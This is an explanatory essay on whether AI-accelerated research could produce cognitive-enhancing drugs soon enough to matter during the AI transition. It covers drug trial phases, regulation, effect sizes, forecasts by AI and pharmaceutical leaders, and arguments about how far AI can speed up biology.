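# Will AI deliver cognitive enhancers within years? Forecasts, drug development timelines and the AI transition

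## Cognitive enhancers, drug trials and the AI transition: the background

A cognitive enhancer is a drug or other treatment that improves memory, attention, reasoning or learning in people without a cognitive disorder. Weak ones already exist, such as caffeine and the prescription stimulants some students take to study. Some AI developers expect much better ones soon because they think AI systems will take over biologists' work and do it far faster. They also expect these systems to overtake people at most other work, in which case governments, companies and voters would have to decide quickly how to respond. Clearer human thinking would be useful then. Could AI produce a good enough cognitive enhancer soon enough to affect how humanity deals with the arrival of very capable AI?

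### What counts as an enhancer

Definitions of enhancement differ mainly over the baseline. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a paper on what neuroscience can add to the ethics of such drugs, sets out the main options. The broadest definition counts any improvement in a capacity, whatever its starting level, that raises a person's chances of a good life. A stricter one counts only improvement beyond a fixed point, such as the species average. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg count a person as enhanced if something has improved a mental function without correcting an identifiable dysfunction, even if that person is not unusually clever.

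According to *Advancing Ethical Neuroscience Research* (Borah, Strand and Chillag, 2016), a US presidential bioethics commission defined enhancement as raising function "above typical or statistically normal ranges". That would exclude a drug that gave a healthy but forgetful official an average memory, even though the official would do the job better. Bostrom and Sandberg's definition is more useful for asking how well people cope with a hard decade.

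*Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, a paper from January 2026, lists drugs, devices such as brain implants, and changes to genes that govern brain growth among cognitive enhancers. Drugs get most of the attention because healthy people already take them. The usual examples are methylphenidate (brand name Ritalin), a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which promotes wakefulness.

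### Disease, fatigue and healthy performance

Forecasts about the brain often fail to distinguish three goals. The first is to treat a disease of cognition. *The impact of neuroscience on society* describes doctors giving cholinesterase inhibitors to people with Alzheimer's disease and methylphenidate to people with ADHD. The second is to restore a tired or ageing brain to an earlier level of performance. Modafinil does something like this for people who have gone without sleep. The third and most ambitious goal is to make a rested, healthy adult think better than that adult ever does unaided.

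In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to bring the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, and new drugs for people who have trouble focusing or are often drowsy. He says less about healthy cognition in general, but thinks it is "probably also possible to improve various cognitive functions across the board" and that AI-accelerated neuroscience is likely to expand human cognitive abilities greatly. He expects all of this within a "compressed 21st century", in which 50 to 100 years of biological progress take 5 to 10. His forecast is better supported for alertness and focus, where he can point to existing drugs and argue that many more remain undiscovered, than for a general improvement in thinking, where he has no such precedent.

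A drug that treats a disease does not necessarily enhance healthy people. *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?* gives the example of insulin, which people with diabetes need but which can harm people without the disease. Stimulants may show a milder version of this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* reports that methylphenidate improved scores on tests of working memory, memory for events and self-control. It also cites studies in which stimulants helped people more the more impaired they were, and others in which normal subjects gained nothing or got worse at some tasks. A plausible reason is that a healthy brain has no shortage of the signalling chemical that the drug replenishes, so the drug may push the level past its optimum. An AI-designed cure for Alzheimer's disease would therefore be weak evidence that an enhancer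 was close.

Drugs that only restore normal performance are an awkward case. A pill that keeps a tired minister sharp through a night of negotiations meets the definition of an enhancer because the minister has no disorder, but it doesn't make the minister perform any better than a night's sleep would.

Research money also tends to favour disease. Borah and colleagues report that the bioethics commission recommended putting maintaining brain health and treating disorders ahead of enhancement. But it also asked funders to support some research on enhancers, partly because existing data on stimulants were inconclusive.

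### How a new drug reaches people

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity researchers want to change. Cholinesterase inhibitors, for example, target an enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. Researchers choose a target on the hypothesis that changing its activity will also change a symptom or ability. Damaged tissue or a faulty gene may suggest a target for treating a disease, but it is much less clear which proteins, if any, limit a healthy adult's reasoning.

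Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target, and modify it until it is potent, reasonably selective and able to reach the right tissue. For most brain drugs, that requires crossing from the blood into the brain. This step does not show whether acting on the target helps anyone.

Animal tests come next, mainly for safety. Before any human trial, a developer must submit animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details and a trial plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Step 3*, the agency's guide to clinical research. The FDA, which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, can put the project on hold if the risks look unreasonable. Animal data help to set the first human dose and identify some harms, but they are a poorer guide to a drug's effects on thinking. Tests on mice can show that a compound damages the liver, but not whether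 it would help someone follow a long legal argument.

US regulations generally divide human testing into three phases, defined in the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*. Phase I is the first use in humans, typically in 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. Researchers learn what the body does with the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises, and they look for early signs of benefit where they can. An enhancer has a small advantage over a dementia drug at this stage because it is meant for healthy people. Researchers could give healthy volunteers cognitive tests from the start, although a group this small would reveal only a large effect.

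Phase II consists of controlled studies in up to several hundred people. Researchers look for evidence that the drug works for a particular use, and for common short-term side effects. The FDA describes these studies as too small to establish whether a drug is beneficial. Researchers assess that in Phase III, which enrols several hundred to several thousand people, by weighing the drug's overall benefit against its overall risk. With more participants, they can also detect side effects too rare to show up in the earlier phases.

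The regulations describe Phase II as a study of patients "with the disease or condition under study", but a healthy person who wants a better memory has neither. *Non-Therapeutic Uses and the FDA* (Zettler, 2018) explains that enhancers for healthy people can still need approval like any other drug, because US law defines drugs to include products meant to affect "any function of the body". After the trials, the FDA reviews whether the drug's benefits outweigh its health risks for the use on the label. It has no authority to refuse a drug on the grounds that enhancement seems unfair or unnatural.

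It is less certain whether the FDA would approve a cognitive enhancer for healthy adults. In *The Coming Collision of Ethics and the FDA*, Pine (2012) found no statutory bar but expected that such a drug would have difficulty getting approved. Zettler gives some reason to doubt that prediction. The agency has authorised hair-growth drugs, Botox for frown lines, breast implants and coloured contact lenses, some of them with small benefits or serious risks, and it has accepted users' own opinions of the results as evidence.

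These precedents are all cosmetic, though, and it is easier to judge a frown line in a mirror than to judge one's own reasoning. Zettler notes that studies of cognitive enhancement tend to measure performance on specific tests, while buyers want a broader improvement. The FDA approves some cancer drugs on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement, such as a shrinking tumour, that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A memory test score would be a similar stand-in for better work, but someone would have to show that higher scores predict better work.

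The last step is uptake, which requires doctors to prescribe the drug, someone to pay for it, and people to want it. Knowledge of the drug's safety keeps changing during this time. Biotility, a biotechnology training programme at the University of Florida, points out that nobody can have complete safety information when a drug is approved. Incomplete safety information matters more for an enhancer than for a cancer drug, because healthy users have less to gain and could take it for decades.

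### Measuring the size of an effect

An approved enhancer might still improve cognition very little. To compare results across tests, researchers take the difference in average scores between people on the drug and people on a placebo, then divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. The result is an effect size in SDs.

IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15, so a gain of 0.2 SD equals 3 IQ points. It would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The conversion to IQ holds only if the drug improves general ability. A person could gain 0.2 SD on a test of recalling word lists without reasoning any better.

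Smaller effects also require larger trials. By the usual formula, a simple comparison of drug and placebo needs about 16 divided by the square of the effect size in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. That is about 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2 SD, and about 100 for 0.4 SD.

Amodei relies on this relationship when he argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that drugs with large effects are approved more easily. Larger effects do reduce the number of participants a trial needs. But they don't shorten the wait for side effects that appear late, which are less acceptable when the user was well to begin with.

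### Powerful AI and the AI transition

"Powerful AI" is the term Amodei prefers to "artificial general intelligence". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies can run at once, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

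The laboratory part of the definition matters most for medicine. Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, has them carried out, interprets the results and invents new methods of measurement. Research of this kind can be called automated biology. Amodei describes it in reply to the many biologists who think of AI as a way to analyse data and object that analysis cannot make up for bad or missing data.

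The AI transition is the period in which AI overtakes humans at most important work and people make the decisions that settle its long-run effects. These decisions might include how fast companies build stronger systems, what evidence of safety governments demand and who controls the results. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a later essay in which Amodei argues that, if progress continues at its past rate, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. People could commit to a course well before AI reaches that level, or keep their options open long afterwards. An enhancer would have to arrive while important choices were still open.

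Powerful AI would speed up neuroscience, but by the time it arrives, the AI transition will be well under way. A drug that only powerful AI could discover would therefore enter its first animal tests during the transition. Less capable AI could start the search earlier but would speed it up less.

### First use, approval and wide use

People who say an enhancer will "arrive" by some year may mean any of three dates. First use is the day a healthy person first takes the treatment, whether in a Phase I trial or privately. Regulatory approval is the day an agency permits its sale for a stated purpose. Wide use begins when a large share of the people who might benefit are taking it.

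The dates need not come in that order. Companies developed methylphenidate and modafinil as treatments, and regulators approved them as such. Healthy people then began taking them off-label (for a purpose the approval does not cover), some with a prescription and some without. A drug can therefore become widely used for enhancement without being approved for it. Current use is hard to estimate. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* cites surveys of healthy people in which between 2% and 45.6% had used enhancers, and much of that variation probably comes from whom the surveys asked and what they counted. Zettler notes that the FDA has sometimes chosen not to enforce its review requirements for non-medical uses, so some products skip approval altogether.

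The relevant date depends on whose thinking needs to improve. A few hundred researchers and officials could in principle start taking an enhancer soon after its first use, but improving the thinking of an electorate would require wide use. The early route is faster because it skips most of the testing. Someone who takes a compound straight after Phase I knows roughly what dose the body tolerates, but very little about whether it works.

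## The forecasts and who makes them

Most people who predict that AI will transform medicine focus on cures. Few mention improving cognition in healthy people, and those who do say less about it than about disease. Amodei's 2024 essay is still the most complete forecast to cover both.

### Amodei's forecast of 2024

Amodei's period of 5 to 10 years starts when powerful AI exists. He doesn't predict when that will be, saying only that it could be as early as 2026 or much later. He expects major discoveries in biology to then come at least ten times as fast, because he thinks a shortage of ingenuity holds them back more than a shortage of resources. He is open to the idea that 1,000 years of progress could happen in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. On what he calls an aggressive timeline,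 the progress he expects could happen 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between late 2031 and late 2036.

His predictions for physical disease vary in strength. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more, though some rare and difficult cancers might persist. He expects medicine to prevent Alzheimer's disease but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. He mentions heart disease only in a catch-all group of ailments for which he expects better treatment. He also thinks the human lifespan could double, to about 150 years.

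He then applies the same 5 to 10 year figure to neuroscience, "for the same reasons", and describes four ways AI could speed it up.

One is ordinary molecular biology, chemistry and genetics. Many existing drugs change alertness, perception or mood by acting on the brain's signalling chemicals, and Amodei thinks AI can help invent many more. An enhancer in pill form would come from this kind of research.

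Another is to measure and alter the activity of individual neurons or small circuits. Amodei's main example is optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. He also mentions "molecular ticker tapes", a proposed way to record large numbers of neurons firing. Tools like these might reveal what happens in the brain when someone reasons well, and so give chemists a target for drugs, even though few healthy people would accept a brain probe to improve their concentration.

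Amodei also expects ideas from AI to help neuroscientists understand how the brain computes. Experiments on artificial neural networks are much easier than experiments on brains, which often require cutting into an animal. He expects some findings from interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, to apply to brains as well, and cites a mechanism that researchers found first in AI systems and later in mouse brains. He hopes this work will uncover the causes of psychosis and mood disorders.

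The remaining route is behavioural. It includes better kinds of therapy and an "AI coach" that studies how a person deals with others and helps them do it better. A coach needs no toxicity tests, so it could reach healthy people years before a new drug. But it would not count as an enhancer if the benefit vanished when it was switched off, because it would have given the person good advice without improving their cognition.

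Amodei explains his dates most clearly for mental illness. He guesses that without AI, scientists following these routes would learn to cure or prevent most of it within 100 years, and concludes that with AI they might do it in 5 to 10. He offers no such estimate for enhancers, which is a serious gap because a speed-up only brings forward what people would have discovered anyway. No speed-up would help if a drug that made healthy adults reason much better is impossible, and if scientists without AI needed 300 years to find one, a tenfold speed-up would still leave a wait of 30 years.

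He first discusses everyday problems that healthy people have, such as a quick temper, anxiety, drowsiness or trouble focusing. He thinks undiscovered drugs similar to caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin might help, as might quite different methods, including targeted light and magnetic fields. He describes a modest benefit, with everyone able to get their brain to behave "a bit better".

The second part concerns what he calls the human baseline. Most of it is about experience, such as more frequent moments of inspiration, compassion or peace. He mentions improving cognition "across the board" in one sentence at the end of that passage, but names no drug or mechanism. His summary predicts a great expansion of cognitive abilities, which is a much stronger claim than the one in the passage. He doesn't specify the size of the effect in either place, so he could mean 3 IQ points or 30.

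He nevertheless thinks enhancers are likely enough to worry about who will get them. He acknowledges the fear that only the rich will get "cognitive enhancement drugs", but replies that, at least in developed countries, markets tend to lower prices and voters will demand access. He is less sure what to do about people who refuse. Those least able to make good decisions might turn down the technologies that would help them decide better. He also guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

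Amodei also wonders whether some treatment could return the adult brain to an earlier, more plastic state in which doctors could reshape it. He raises this for conditions rooted in brain structure, including some intellectual disabilities, and says he is very uncertain about it. If it worked, it would be a more promising start for large gains in healthy people than another stimulant. He leaves mind uploading, the copying of a person's brain into software, out of his forecast. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle but will probably take longer than 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI.

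Amodei calls his predictions guesses, says that everything in the essay could easily be wrong, and admits that he compiled his list of medical advances without any rigorous method. He would like specialists to write a better version. He has some relevant experience, having built probes for studying small groups of neurons and worked on ways of measuring proteins, but he says he is no expert in psychiatric disease and has not followed computational neuroscience closely in recent years.

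### What Amodei said in 2026

Amodei's later statements have been mostly about disease, and some have been more cautious than others. He restated his views early on in an interview with the American television programme *60 Minutes*, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises. He said that AI working with top scientists could make medical progress ten times as fast, and he hoped it would help to treat most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and even double the human lifespan. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described his earlier essay more mildly, as suggesting that AI could contribute to enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and other fields.

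In August, Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, his own included, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought the promise to cure cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive, and that only an actual cure would change their minds. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that he saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine but vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments.

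Less than six weeks later, on 23 September, Amodei again gave a timeline. After Anthropic's model Claude had found a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes, he predicted that AI could help to cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. A Chinese account, 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), includes his condition that AI be applied at every stage of biomedical research and development. That condition is demanding because it covers trials and manufacturing as well as the search for molecules.

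Amodei gave the boldest version on 10 November, in a video for investors considering buying Anthropic's shares. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, compares this with the letter that Anthropic's seven founders wrote to investors. The founders wrote more cautiously that AI would greatly accelerate biology and medicine, "potentially" curing a list of diseases, and the list in that passage does not include mental illness.

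About a week later, after the shares had begun trading, Amodei again sounded cautious. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quotes him as saying that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and clinical trials "will still take time", although he expected AI to speed them up substantially.

The video's forecast of "less than a decade" from November 2026 ends in late 2036, as does the essay's aggressive timeline. But the essay's timeline starts only once powerful AI exists, while viewers of the video heard a forecast that started immediately. For both to hold, powerful AI would have to exist by late 2031 if biology then advanced at the fastest rate Amodei expects, or exist already if it advanced at the slowest. His predictions also became bolder. In 2024 he expected better treatment for heart disease and thought that most mental illness could "probably"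 be cured. By 2026 he was predicting that both would become things of the past.

Amodei had a lot to gain from investors' optimism. Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, and *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) describes the pressure it now faces from shareholders to make money from its technology. Experts told CBS News that the company's work on drug discovery could become lucrative (*Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*). In 2024, Amodei himself gave the risk of sounding like a propagandist as one reason for his company to say little about AI's benefits.

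He may well believe the forecast despite his financial interest. He made it two years before the share sale, and he has a personal reason to care about how slowly medicine advances, because his father died of a disease for which a treatment appeared a few years later. His financial interest is a reason to give the forecast less weight, but it doesn't make the forecast false. His admissions that AI companies have yet to deliver and that trials will still take time deserve more weight, because they did nothing to help sell shares.

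### Other forecasters

Demis Hassabis may be better placed than anyone else on this list to forecast enhancers. He trained as a cognitive neuroscientist, heads Google's AI division, and shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But his public predictions are about disease. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports that Hassabis has argued AI could cut a stage of drug discovery from the usual decade to a few weeks, and that he has spoken of a possible "end of disease" within the next ten years. These claims are very different, because a promising molecule found in weeks would still need to go through all the tests in animals and people. Hassabis also has a direct financial interest, since he founded Isomorphic Labs, a company that designs drugs with AI.

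Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has promised less. In a September 2025 blog post, which Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes, he wrote that "maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". (Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.) The sentence has no date, and its condition is an amount of computing power, which OpenAI needs investors to pay for. Even after AI worked out how to cure cancer, it would be a long time before anyone was cured. Altman's background is in software and investment, not biology.

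According to 凤凰网科技, Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, has said that AI may help defeat cancer within the lifetime of the present generation, which could mean fifty years or more. That makes his forecast much less likely to be wrong than Amodei's, but of little use for questions about the AI transition.

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil is the clearest exception to the focus on cures. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* he predicts that during the 2030s tiny devices in the brain will connect its outer layers to computers in the cloud, letting people think with far more than their own neurons. This would be strong intelligence amplification, meaning that people would think far better than the most capable people do today, and it would come from a device instead of a drug. He also expects AI to match human ability by 2029, and medicine to start adding more than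 a year to life expectancy each year soon afterwards, at least for the best-informed patients. Kurzweil has worked on AI for decades but is not a neuroscientist. Nobody has built the machines his forecast depends on, which would have to enter a healthy brain safely and exchange signals with huge numbers of neurons.

| Forecaster | Cures | Enhancement | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Most cancer and mental illness; prevention of Alzheimer's disease | Better focus and alertness; probably better cognition in general | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists |
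| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, mental illness | None reported | Before late 2036 | "If we do this right" |
| Hassabis | All disease | None reported | Within about ten years | None reported |
| Altman, 2025 | Cancer | None reported | No date | AI stays on its present path; perhaps 10 gigawatts of computing power |
| Haas | Cancer | None reported | Within the present generation's lifetime | None reported |
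| Kurzweil, 2024 | Rapid gains in lifespan | Brains connected to computers | The 2030s | Tiny devices that work safely inside the brain |

The forecasters agree less than they appear to in the table. Only two of the six rows contain a forecast of enhancement, and those two concern different kinds. Amodei mostly has in mind drugs and other treatments that adjust the existing brain, while Kurzweil wants to add to it.

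No one can yet check how good these people are at this kind of prediction. None of the forecasts in the table comes with a probability, and "relics of the past" is too vague to score, because it's unclear whether the phrase would cover a disease that became rare in rich countries but still killed millions elsewhere. The forecasts show that some well-informed people think very fast progress is possible, and they set out the conditions that would have to hold, but they are weak evidence that it will happen. The forecasters all work in technology and read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

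### Drug makers and researchers

People who develop drugs tend to forecast smaller changes. Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the Swiss drug maker Novartis, suggests that AI could cut the time needed to develop a drug from twelve years to seven or eight, and raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. A project that started in January 2027 would then finish in 2034 or 2035 instead of 2039. The higher success rate may matter just as much. If projects succeed or fail independently, a company that wants at least an even chance of getting one or more drugs approved has to start nine projects at a success rate of 8%, but only four at 16%.

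These would be very large gains for the industry, but they fall well short of a compressed century. Narasimhan's figures imply development about 1.6 times as fast, while Amodei expects discoveries to come ten times as fast and thinks a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year. Even at a 16% success rate, five drugs in six would fail. Narasimhan, too, has an interest, since investors like to hear that research will become cheaper. But his figures are specific enough to compare with the results in ten years.

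Dave Ricks, chief executive of the American drug maker Eli Lilly, replied to the investor video. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reproduces the reply in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Ricks thought the outcome Amodei described would be amazing but was "not likely", and he expected progress to be "steady and incremental". His reasons were that "the map of biology is still largely a blank page" and that randomised trials in humans delay everything else.

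In a podcast interview a month earlier, Ricks had put a number on the first reason, saying that people may know only about 10% of biology, as DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长* (2026) reports. That figure is an impression, not a measurement, and Rich Law, another of the critics whom Marcus quotes, estimates that data exist for under 1% of biology. But both are right that an AI system cannot reason its way to facts that nobody has collected. Amodei agrees that missing data can limit what intelligence achieves. He expects automated biology to supply the data, so his disagreement with Ricks is about how long those experiments would take.

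Ricks knows from running a large drug company what trials cost and how often they fail. His business interests could bias him in either direction. Lilly would profit if AI found better drugs, and he says he is excited about its use in the industry. But running large trials is one of Lilly's strengths, so he has little reason to tell investors that trials will soon matter less.

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was blunter and called such projections "complete BS". His evidence, Shrivastav reports, was that Vertex had assessed about 50 AI firms tasked with analysing 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a viable drug on its own. This is a good reason to distrust AI firms' sales claims, but it is much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, because sifting through a list of compounds is a much narrower task than automated biology.

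Medical researchers publicly objected within a day or two of the video. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness within ten years was impossible, according to Constantin. The cardiologist Eric Topol said much the same, and his view carries extra weight because he describes himself as very optimistic about AI's effect on health. Rod Wong, a physician who also expects AI to shorten timelines greatly, pointed out that developers are not allowed to skip steps such as mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with the FDA. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, noted that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s. He thought a more realistic goal was to make advanced cancer a chronic disease that people live with, as many now do with HIV.

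Marcus, who collected most of these replies, is hostile to Anthropic and had just published an essay explaining why he would not buy its shares. He picked posts that agreed with him, so they show that serious people object but not how many. Several other people he quotes compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. The comparison is unfair because Holmes lied about what her company's machines could already do, whereas Amodei made a prediction and said within days that there were only early results so far.

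The physician Emilia Javorsky lost her father to cancer over a decade ago. Before writing an essay on the claim that superintelligence would cure the disease, she went back through the medical literature to see how much had changed since his death. She explains her doubts in the Center for Humane Technology's interview *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. Amodei also lost his father, and concluded that medicine has to move faster.

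These critics were all talking about disease, and their objections do not apply equally to enhancers. Cancer is many diseases, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone will eliminate it in ten years. But one working drug would be enough for enhancement, even if it did not work for everyone. So a person could agree with Topol that curing all four diseases by 2036 is impossible and still expect a useful enhancer by then.

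The objection about trials applies in full. Ricks's blank page may be an even bigger problem, because a healthy mind has no fault that researchers could use to find a drug target, and neither Amodei nor his critics have suggested where to start.

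## Arguments about how far AI can speed up research

Amodei and his critics agree that slow experiments and missing data limit progress in biology, but they disagree about how much a huge supply of brilliant researchers could achieve despite these limits. He estimates at least a tenfold speed-up, based on an argument about biology in general that he then extends to neuroscience.

### The case for a tenfold speed-up

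Amodei uses an idea from economics to ask how much a field of research would gain from more intelligence if nothing else changed. He calls this gain the marginal return to intelligence, and lists five things that can limit it, much as a lack of planes limits what an air force gains from more pilots. The last column of the table applies these limits to the search for a cognitive enhancer.

| Limit | Amodei's example | In the search for an enhancer |
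|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace | Researchers must wait to see whether a gain lasts and whether users become dependent |
| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without more accelerator data | Nobody can record most of what happens inside a healthy person's brain cells during reasoning |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | A drug that sharpens attention may also disturb sleep, mood or appetite |
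| Constraints from humans | Laws require clinical trials | Ethics committees accept little risk to healthy volunteers |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Little direct effect |

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but most of them to loosen with time. Very capable AI might, for example, find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help redesign the trial system.

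He then argues that biology has more to gain from intelligence than the list implies. By his estimate, scientists make about one major discovery a year, and these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as gene editing, cheap genome sequencing and better microscopes. He thinks most other progress would speed up too if such discoveries came ten times as often.

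Amodei argues from past discoveries that cleverer researchers would make more of them. A very small number of people made these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many successful projects were also cheap, or began as afterthoughts, so he concludes that ideas were scarcer than money.

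He adds that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel. He believes hundreds remain to be made. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar figure for technology in general, arguing that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of progress in a decade.

### Do the premises hold for the brain?

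Tools have driven neuroscience. Besides optogenetics, Amodei mentions CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that fine details become visible. But all three are ways of studying the brain, and none has given healthy people a better memory. Researchers still have to use such tools to find out what limits human reasoning, then choose a target and make a drug. Having ten times as many tools would help much more with finding those limits than with making the drug.

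The evidence about skill is weaker than it looks. A scientist who makes one famous discovery attracts money, equipment and gifted students, and so has a better chance of making another even if the first was lucky. Discoveries that supposedly could have been made earlier also look more obvious afterwards than they did at the time. Biologists worked out what CRISPR does in bacteria partly by matching its sequences to those of viruses, and the databases this required hardly existed in the 1980s. Better reasoning would probably have shortened the 25-year delay but not eliminated it.

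The best reason to hope for an early enhancer is that researchers may have missed connections in published results. If an existing drug improves thinking in healthy people and nobody has noticed, an AI system could find hints of this in those results, and developers would already know a lot about the drug's safety. An AI system is much more likely to find an overlooked drug like caffeine or modafinil by ingenuity alone than to find a drug for a part of the brain that nobody understands.

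The premise that discoveries are independent of each other fits cognitive enhancement worst. Large gains in general reasoning would probably require a chain of discoveries, from a way to measure the relevant brain activity to a theory of it, a drug target and a molecule, and each step would have to wait for the one before. Amodei allows for such chains, and they are one reason he doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year.

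Adding more researchers also may not bring more progress at all. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the world has already added a great many researchers without the growth that economic models predict. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort would have to double every 13 years to keep progress steady, and after a century's worth of discoveries, each one would take about 200 times as much effort as at the start.

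A compressed century might still be possible, because Amodei imagines millions of AI researchers, each working faster than a human. They might supply 200 times as much research effort if that effort consists of thinking, but they would find it much harder to run 200 times as many experiments on animals and people.

### How much time a speed-up saves

A simple formula shows what this means for a single drug. Divide the project into work that AI can compress, such as reading, planning and designing molecules, and delay that it cannot, such as waiting for animals to age. Then:

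new duration = irreducible delay + (compressible work ÷ speed-up)

Suppose a project takes 12 years, of which 3.5 are work that AI can speed up and 8.5 are fixed delay. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, it takes 0.35 years and the whole project takes 8.85, a saving of 26%. Even if the work took no time, the project would still take 8.5 years. Halving the fixed delay would save 4.25 years, more than any speed-up of the work could save.

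Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. If some fraction of a job has to happen in sequence, extra processors can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most one divided by that fraction. In the example, the fixed fraction is about 71%, so the project can go at most 1.4 times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to work with AI agents, also describes a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, under which extra processors can do more jobs in the same time even if they cannot finish one job much sooner.

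Amodei's tenfold figure is a rate of discovery, so it could hold even if AI saved little time on each drug. AI might start ten times as many projects a year, and after about nine years ten times as many drugs might arrive each year. That would transform medicine, but the first enhancer would still take almost nine years to arrive. A compressed century requires the fixed delay to shrink as well. The 12-year project would have to take 1.2 years to go ten times as fast overall. Even if AI did the compressible work 100 times as fast, the fixed delay could then be no longer than about 14 months.

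How much of the delay is unavoidable depends partly on how far laboratory work can be automated. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that AI agents can already automate much of research, from first idea to written paper, apart from the real-world experiments. Self-driving laboratories, in which machines run and measure experiments automatically, are meant to speed up the experiments too. They can work when no staff are present, but a mouse still has to grow old enough to learn a maze.

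Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds delays unrelated to biology. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and recruiting people for a clinical study can take years. A rich company could avoid the grant delay by paying for the research itself, and recruitment is easier when the study needs healthy adults instead of patients with a rare disease. A large share of the 8.5 years in the example could therefore be cut, though more by money and rule changes than by intelligence.

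The speed with which AI has transformed programming is a poor guide to medicine, because software development has far less fixed delay. When an AI system writes a faulty program, the fault can be detected in seconds. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, notes that AI can write and test code thousands of times without touching the physical world, whereas testing a drug requires physical processes.

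### Running many projects at once

Parallel projects can make up for a high failure rate. If each of *n* projects has a chance *p* of success, and the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each project has a 6% chance of success, 20 projects have a 71% chance of producing at least one success. This is the best argument for expecting abundant AI labour to matter even when trials are slow. But each project still takes 8.85 years, so running 20 of them makes it more likely that an enhancer will exist after that time but does not shorten the wait.

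The calculation also assumes that the projects fail for unrelated reasons. Drug developers often rely on the same theory, and if it is wrong, their projects fail together. For Alzheimer's disease, many companies spent decades on drugs against beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and most of those drugs failed. Amodei says only that the disease is "somehow related" to the protein and that the details seem very complex.

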